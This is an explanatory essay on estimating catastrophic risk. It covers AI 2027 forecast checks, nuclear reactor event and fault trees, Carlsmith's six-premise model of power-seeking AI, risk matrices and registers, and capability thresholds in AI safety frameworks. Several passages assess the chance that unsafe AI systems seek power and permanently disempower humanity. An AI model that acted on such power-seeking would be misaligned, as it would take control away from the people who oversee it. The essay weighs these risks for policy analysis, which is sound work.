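In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

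### How the story compares with events

Early checks were favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the autumn of 2025, judged that reality was about a month behind the predictions for the middle of that year. The figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave for all of 2025, 65% of the story's speed, hid large differences between items:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI fixes 85% of a standard set of software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
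| Leading company's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0–2 months |

The figure also depends on how one averages. Taking the average of the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75% or 84%.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%, partly because they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation. The story's early-2026 section, "Coding Automation", held up well, but its mid-2026 section, in which China merges its AI companies' research under one leading firm, mostly did not. They called public concern about AI their largest quantitative error, since the poll they had chosen to measure it showed no progress.

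At 75% of the story's pace, full automation of coding would come in mid-2027. Kokotajlo noted that three other methods gave similar dates, which made him more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three, and the team admits it may have been unconsciously biased, so the four estimates are far from independent.

Grading by pace also assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed, so any growth forecast that proves too high will look right but too early. The political predictions test the scenario better, because an event such as a merger in China either happens or doesn't, and they have done worse than the technical ones. The central claim, that AI goes from automating coding to outperforming people at everything within a single year, has not yet been tested.

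The story has had an influence. The AI Futures Project followed it in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which sets out a plan instead of a prediction, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Lifland told AXRP that danger feels "more pressing or real" in a story than in an abstract argument. The same effect contributes to the conjunction fallacy, in which people can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it.

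### Trees for accidents

A machine may fail in many ways, so engineers can't rely on one scenario. An event tree starts from one fault and branches at each later step. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency pumps then fail one time in 100, and if they do, the building around the reactor leaks one time in 10.

| Path | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
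| Pipe breaks, pumps work | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Pipe breaks, pumps fail, building holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| Pipe breaks, pumps fail, building leaks | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The chance that radioactive material escapes is one in a million a year.

A fault tree works in the other direction, from a failure back to its causes. Suppose the plant needs only one of its two pumps, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But suppose both pumps run off one power cable, which fails one time in 50. The plant then loses both pumps if the cable fails or if both break down, and the chance rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. A fault tree that omits the cable would therefore put the risk of a release at about a third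 of its true value.

### The reactor studies

In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, drew event trees and fault trees for two power plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to the summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people in a year as falling meteorites were.

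After critics objected, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that trees were a sound method and that regulators should use them more. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. One reason was how the study handled shared causes. When Rasmussen's team didn't know how closely two failures were connected, it often took the geometric mean of the probabilities for no connection and complete connection. For the two pumps, that is the square root of 1% × 10%, or about 3%. This happens to fit the example with the cable, but nothing about the pumps justifies using the geometric mean.

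In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study gained some credit after the accident because it had found small leaks and human error to be larger dangers than the big pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

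The commission's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Critics of a 1987 draft complained that the analysts had collected expert opinion too informally, so the analysts set up a fixed procedure for the final version of 1990. They chose the questions that mattered most to the result and recruited panels from industry, universities and national laboratories. The experts received training in stating probabilities, studied the evidence, and met to present their reasoning. Each then gave probability distributions in a private interview, and the analysts averaged them with equal weights. The meeting let the experts share what they knew, while the private interviews limited the group pressure that RAND had worried about. For the Surry plant in Virginia, the estimated chance of severe core damage from faults inside the plant ranged from about 7 to 130 in a million per year.

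Unlike models of AI catastrophe, reactor risk models can be checked against accident records. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years combined, and five cores have melted badly, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, whereas WASH-1400's rate implies one. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team studied only two American plants, but three of the five cores melted after a single tsunami, the kind of shared cause that worried the Lewis group.

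Models can also leave out whole branches. According to the National Academies, engineers used these methods on nuclear weapons, for example to show that a bomb would almost never explode by accident, but few examined how such an accident during a crisis might start a war.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, contains the best-known step model of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith asks whether, by 2070, people will lose control of AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works. He splits the question into six premises, each conditional on those before it. Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, whose medians are in the last column.

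| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
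| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Because the estimate is a product of probabilities, small increases in several of them can double it. Raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, for example, would bring it above 10%.

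Carlsmith also published the views of 12 reviewers. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), with a median just under 3%. Lifland gave 30% and Kokotajlo 65%, some years before they wrote *AI 2027*. Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agreed on the first premise, at 75% and 77%, but gave the third 0.1% and 75% respectively. The best argument for splitting the question is that it shows where reviewers disagree, which a single figure from each would not.

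The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, but thought those systems were much less likely to cause a disaster. As Carlsmith notes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, they put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%. Their medians for the separate premises multiply to 0.2%, because the median forecaster differs from premise to premise. They gave 6% on a supplementary question.

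### Whether splitting lowers the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the main objection to step-by-step models the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and a candidate who had survived the early stages was more likely to survive the later ones.

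Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to allow for this, because each assumes that the earlier premises are true, but people may not imagine that fully. Suppose someone thinks controlling AI is equally likely to be hard, so that each of six steps has a 90% chance, or easy, so that each has a 30% chance. Without further information, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. But if the first step happens, it becomes more likely that control is hard, and the chance of the second step rises to 75%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, or 27%. Someone who forgets to update after each step will underestimate the risk by a factor of almost six.

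Carlsmith accepted that this could happen, and that reluctance to assign any premise a probability as high as 98% would lower the product further. He also acknowledged that a catastrophe could occur without all six premises being true, which makes his 5% a lower bound. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%, presumably for these reasons.

Soares objected that if survival requires many things to go right, the argument should split survival into steps, rather than catastrophe. If six safeguards are all needed and each has a 90% chance of working, there is a 53% chance that all of them work and a 47% chance of disaster. Lifland similarly complained that listing the conditions for catastrophe draws attention away from what people would have to achieve to be safe.

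The effect of splitting an event therefore depends on how it is split. Breaking it into steps that must all happen tends to lower the estimate, and breaking it into alternative ways of happening tends to raise it, as in the experiment with the car that wouldn't start. Carlsmith fairly replied that some events do require many things to happen, and that a direct guess hides these steps without removing them. He also restated his argument with fewer premises and in terms of survival, keeping his probabilities consistent across the versions. This checks his arithmetic, though he had already settled on the answer.

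Two of his doubts concern the whole exercise. He had a sense that very specific visions of the future are usually wrong, which suggests that the writer of a detailed scenario can commit the conjunction fallacy too. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

The newest step models address smaller, nearer-term harms. In December 2025 the French organisation SaferAI and its partners published nine models of cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In the companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues credit nuclear engineers for the use of expert elicitation, and the Delphi method for the way they conduct it.

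Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. To estimate the chance of success, analysts split an attack into stages from a standard catalogue. From reports of past attacks, they first estimate every factor for a world in which criminals barely use AI, and a specialist checks the values. Experts then estimate how the factors would change if AI could solve problems of a given difficulty in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks.

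As a made-up example, suppose 50 groups each make 10 attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success causes $500,000 in damage. The expected yearly damage is $5 million. If AI raises the number of groups and the damage per success by 20% each, and the attacks per group and the success rate by 50% each, the total becomes $16.2 million. The damage more than triples, although no factor rises by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way, so if an expert overstates all four factors by 30%, the total is almost three times the correct figure.

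The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, so each factor is a spread of values. The modellers link the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. Here the benchmark score feeds into the others. A computer then repeatedly draws one value for each factor and multiplies them, which produces a distribution of yearly damage that preserves the disagreement between experts. The aim is to support statements such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

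In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised expected damage above the level without AI. It rose much further if AI could solve every task in the benchmarks. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than experts, or the reverse, and no single factor explained most of the increase. In the models, AI appeared to help most with three of the 14 types of attack stage in the catalogue: getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. This could help defenders decide where to start, though the estimates varied widely.

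The nine human experts worked through one of the models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable AI. The language model used in place of experts closely matched the humans on probabilities but predicted smaller changes in quantities, so its total risk estimate was lower. Its estimates also showed less uncertainty, especially for very capable AI, and there is no reason to think it had better information.

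The SaferAI team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The link between benchmarks and crime is the weakest part of the model, because a contest problem has a known solution and no defender who notices the attack. The benchmarks may also become too easy to measure progress. The best systems had solved 82% of Cybench's tasks by the end of 2025, and once AI solves them all, the score can't rise even if AI keeps improving.

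The models have an advantage over Carlsmith's and over *AI 2027*'s account of 2030 because they can soon be tested against actual losses. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses barely change, its makers will know it needs correcting. A rise in losses would be harder to interpret than no rise, because few losses can yet be traced directly to AI.

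## Risk registers and thresholds for action

Officials can't decide what to do from an estimate of expected damage alone. Somebody has to compare the risk with others that would need money from the same budget, or with a threshold beyond which action is compulsory. Organisations usually compare risks with one another in a register, often with the help of a matrix.

### Engineers and project managers

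A likelihood-severity matrix is a grid in which the row shows how often a harm occurs, the column shows how bad it is, and the colour of the cell gives its priority. It came from system safety, the branch of American military engineering that looks for hazards in a weapon before anyone gets hurt. RAND had little to do with matrices or registers. McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* traces the matrix through successive versions of one military standard. The 1969 version had no matrix, the 1977 version added levels of probability, and the 1984 version included a matrix in an appendix.

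In 1993 the standard gained example probabilities chosen by a committee. There were too few levels to make each a tenth of the one before, so the committee jumped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where a probability that low had seemed out of reach.

The register owes more to project management. Murray's *Risk management* (1998) describes a programme that keeps a register or database of risks and names "risk owners" who answer for them. *The ascent of risk*, from the Project Management Institute (PMI), covers a later revision of the institute's standard guide, which added the register. The owner's name may be the most useful entry, because it tells everyone else whom to ask.

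### Ranking the smaller risk higher

Suppose a company sets thresholds at a 50% yearly chance and $500,000 of damage. It rates a risk low if it is below both thresholds, medium if it is above one, and high if it is above both. Risk A is a 35% chance of losing $400,000, so it is low. Risk B is a 15% chance of losing $600,000, so it is medium. The company will deal with B first, although A's expected loss is $140,000 a year and B's is only $90,000.

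In 2008 the risk analyst Anthony Cox showed that such mistakes can be systematic when more severe risks are rarer. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out his argument. In the example, the chance and the damage in millions of dollars add up to 0.75 for both A and B. Every medium risk that fits this pattern has an expected loss below $125,000, and every low risk has one above it, so a coin toss would rank a medium risk against a low one better than the matrix does. Severe risks are commonly rarer, because organisations have usually dealt with the hazards that were both frequent and severe.

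Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats another of Cox's examples, based on the 1993 military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent. The one-ounce spill would probably count as negligible damage and get a medium rating, while the ten-pound leak would get a high one, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

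Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, but the matrix did not rank any low risk above a medium one until the team added invented infections to fill gaps in the data. However, the matrix put risks that differed a thousandfold into the same low category. The team recommended using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. Their "true" ranking also depended on severity scores from 10 to 100,000, which they assigned by judgement.

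*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, strongly recommends risk matrices to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. They are easy to use and let a company compare catastrophic AI risks with its ordinary ones. If nobody can estimate a risk's likelihood, the review suggests rating vulnerability instead. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, had already rejected the idea that a coarse ranking is better than none. Even in an emergency, he prefers a very simple calculation or an expert's openly subjective opinion, because a matrix makes the same opinion look objective.

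Rozell has the better case when people have rough numbers, because anyone who can put a risk in a row labelled "1–5%" can also multiply 3% by the likely damage. The matrix is more defensible when people would otherwise not discuss the risks at all, though it doesn't necessarily make them clearer. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people in which matrices were not always better than a short paragraph of text.

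### How many accidental nuclear explosions are acceptable?

In 1955, three years before Iklé's memorandum at RAND, the US Army's Office of Special Weapons Developments tried to set a limit for accidental nuclear explosions. *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, preserves the Office's reasoning. The Project was a military command based at Sandia, not the Sandia weapons laboratory, though its report is often called a Sandia report.

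The Army's analysts calculated what size of nuclear explosion would have done as much harm as each major American catastrophe of the previous fifty years. They then plotted how often disasters of each size had occurred. Since the country had survived these disasters, they inferred that it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate. They proposed that rate for wartime and about a tenth of it for peacetime.

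| Size of explosion | Acceptable peacetime rate per year |
|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 |
| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 |
| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 |

The top row is the limit for a large hydrogen bomb. The Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons, belongs in the fourth.

A weapon designer needs a limit for each weapon, so the 1957 report multiplies the accepted national yearly rate by the years a weapon spends in the stockpile and divides by the number of weapons. If the country accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accidental explosion from a class of 1,000 weapons, and each is kept for ten years, the limit for each weapon is a 1 in a million chance over its lifetime.

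The author noticed that the Army's limit for the smallest weapons would allow a roughly 40% chance of at least one accident in ten years, and tightened it. The recommended goal for all weapons was a probability of less than 1 in 10 million over a weapon's stockpile life. This covered every cause, including human error and sabotage, whereas earlier requirements had often covered only component failure. The author guessed that human error was about ten times as likely as component failure to set off a weapon, so components got a tenth of the allowance. If the goal made a weapon militarily unusable, looser limits applied, such as 1 in 50,000 for larger weapons kept ready for use.

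Surviving a disaster doesn't make it acceptable, and accidental explosions would come on top of floods and earthquakes. The 1957 author admitted that the public might forgive nature but would probably blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists. Unlike an earthquake, an accidental explosion could also be mistaken for an enemy attack and provoke retaliation. Together, the limits in the six rows allow a 6% chance per year of an accidental nuclear explosion, or about one every 17 years.

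In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman found what looked like another mistake. He estimated that natural disasters killed about 500 Americans a year. For a bomb with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding to kill that many on average, one explosion would have to kill 50 million people, roughly a third of the population. He suspected sloppy work, but his calculation leaves out the reduction to a tenth for peacetime. Including it lowers the figure to 5 million, which one of the largest bombs could kill if it exploded over a big city, so the Army's arithmetic was probably sounder than its premise.

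### A list of 1,725 risks

Setting limits for AI requires knowing which risks they should cover. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built a public database of risks from existing lists. In April 2024 they searched for documents that classify AI risks and found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices which records were likely to be relevant, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts' suggestions have since brought the total to 74 documents, which contain 1,725 risks. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) covers the latest expansion, which added nine of the documents and about 200 risks.

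The team sorted the risks by adapting an existing classification until it fit the material. The final version has seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse by malicious actors, split into 24 subdomains. A second classification covers whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release.

A list like this can show which risks people leave out. The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of documents covered risks from several AI systems interacting. It also helps people notice when they use one word for different things, such as "privacy" for both a model leaking its training data and a government spying on its citizens.

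Slattery and colleagues recorded neither likelihood nor severity, so their list can't show which risks matter most. Counting entries doesn't show this either, since many of the 1,725 are the same risk in different authors' words. About 62% of the listed risks arise after an AI system's release and 13% before it, but these shares reflect what authors chose to write about. The team also has not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

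The later Delphi study of 272 experts supplied the missing ratings, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Delphi findings* plots the 24 subdomains by severity and likelihood. A risk's position on both axes comes from the same percentages for each level of harm, even though the plot looks like a risk matrix. A risk with higher percentages at the worst levels scores higher on both axes, so the second axis adds little.

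A register also needs owners. The experts gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, but Saeri and colleagues point out that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may take it.

### AI in Britain's risk register

The British government publishes a National Risk Register of emergencies that could hit the country. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, and government departments and outside specialists judge how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Sutherland and colleagues list the five likelihood bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Each boundary is five times the one below, so specialists who disagree by a factor of two will often choose the same band.

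The 2023 edition listed AI among the "chronic" risks, slow, continuing problems that officials described in words and did not put on the matrix. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis. AI therefore had no likelihood rating of its own, although it could make rated risks such as cyberattacks more likely.

The bands would do little to distinguish the MIT panel's risks. With or without new safeguards, the panel's average estimates of the chance of catastrophe within five years range from about 5% to a little over 20%, so all 24 risks would fall into the 5–25% band. A risk with a 6% chance and one with a 21% chance would get the same likelihood rating.

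### Capabilities instead of probabilities

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter estimate the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, including chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They may express each estimate as a number, a cell in a matrix or a word such as "moderate".

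Signatories must then decide whether the risk is acceptable before they release the model. They set their own risk tiers, which they must define by what a model can do. They may add risk estimates, but the code sets no maximum probability. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models defines a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds, but it sets no maximum probability either.

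Developers had already set their own capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework as revised in April 2025, a model reaches the "high" level in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, and it then needs stronger safeguards before release. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted similar thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of its thresholds, a decision that did not require estimating the likelihood of an attack.

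Before releasing a model, a company can test in a few weeks whether it gives correct instructions for growing a virus. The probability of a deadly attack also depends on how many people want to commit one, what other companies have released and how well governments respond. No one can check an estimate of that probability unless the disaster happens. A company may also have a less admirable reason not to publish one, since an estimate that its product had a 2% chance of killing a million people could be used against it in court.

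Nuclear engineers could start with a limit on the rate of accidents for the whole country and derive a limit on the failure rate of a component, which a laboratory could estimate from tests. AI developers can't do this because no one knows reliably how much a higher score on a biology test raises the chance of an epidemic. SaferAI's models of cybercrime are an early attempt to link test scores to a smaller harm.

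Choosing a capability threshold still involves a judgement about probability. Whoever sets it has decided that models just below it are safe enough without the extra protection, but usually doesn't say how safe that is. Companies can also move the threshold or change what happens when a model crosses it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

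Several developers also use safety cases, as British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms do. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that a model can't cause the harm in question, or that its safeguards would stop an attempt. This is more demanding than a test score because reviewers can challenge each step of the argument. But reviewers still need a limit that defines "safe enough".

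### Is a 10% chance in five years intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues write that many ordinary rules on risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable". In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), their colleague Neil Thompson compares AI with nuclear power and aviation. The PPC Land trade news article *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* attributes the standard to American rules for dams and water infrastructure.

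Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A 10% chance over five years of an event that kills a million people is about 2% a year, a hundred times that limit.

The conclusion follows only if the 10% is a chance of deaths, but the MIT study's definition also covers a loss of more than $100 billion. By Hellman's version of the Army's reasoning, a 1 in 2,000 annual chance of an event that kills a million Americans would be acceptable, because it amounts to 500 expected deaths a year. That chance is 0.25% over five years, so 10% would be forty times too high. But four hurricanes since 2005 have each cost the United States more than $100 billion in today's money, about one every five years. Compared with natural disasters, a 10% chance of such a loss in five years would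 be acceptable.

The 10% also has to be a reasonable estimate of how often such things happen. Saeri and colleagues themselves present their figures only as expert belief, so they can't compare them directly with a regulator's limit, as they do in their discussion. (Critics who think such probabilities too unreliable for policy would stop here.)

How a register divides risks also affects which ones reach a threshold. If it splits one 10% risk into five unrelated 2% risks, all five fall below a 10% threshold, though nothing has become safer. The Army's table had the same problem. Another problem is that several of the MIT study's 24 risks, such as rising inequality, are trends with no single owner, whereas a regulator can order a dam's owner to strengthen the dam.

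The case for calling AI risk intolerable is stronger if it doesn't rely on the 10% figure. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill at least 800 million people by 2030, or roughly 1 in 80,000 a year. If the British limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 800 million deaths is 1 in 80 billion a year, and the superforecasters' estimate is a million times higher than that.

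AI would fail a rule written for factories and dams even if the superforecasters were right. Nuclear arsenals would also fail it, but governments keep them because they think the benefits are worth the danger. Failing the rule therefore doesn't settle whether a government should accept a risk. Whether the chance is 10% or 0.01% still matters a great deal for how much a government should spend on reducing it, or how much delay it should accept.

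### Whether officials have used the numbers

The 1957 report had no official standing. Its cover note said that the command had published it "only for the exchange and stimulation of ideas". In 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation: 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and 1 in a million for a weapon caught in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash. The laboratories then designed new weapons to meet these limits.

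Comparable cases are hard to find for AI. Politicians mention experts' estimates in speeches and hearings, but the European code and the Californian law contain no probability from a survey, a tournament or a Delphi panel. Warnings without numbers may have had more effect. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Within weeks the British government announced that it would host the first international summit on AI safety. Concern about AI was already growing, so nobody can say how much the statement contributed to that decision.

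The clearest actions have come from companies, such as Anthropic's adoption of stricter safeguards in May 2025, and were based on tests of what models could do. MIT Sloan reports that the Delphi team will next read public documents from AI developers and other large companies to see whether their responses are proportionate to the experts' concern. Those documents can show which risks a company has addressed, but probably not whether an expert's estimate changed its decisions.
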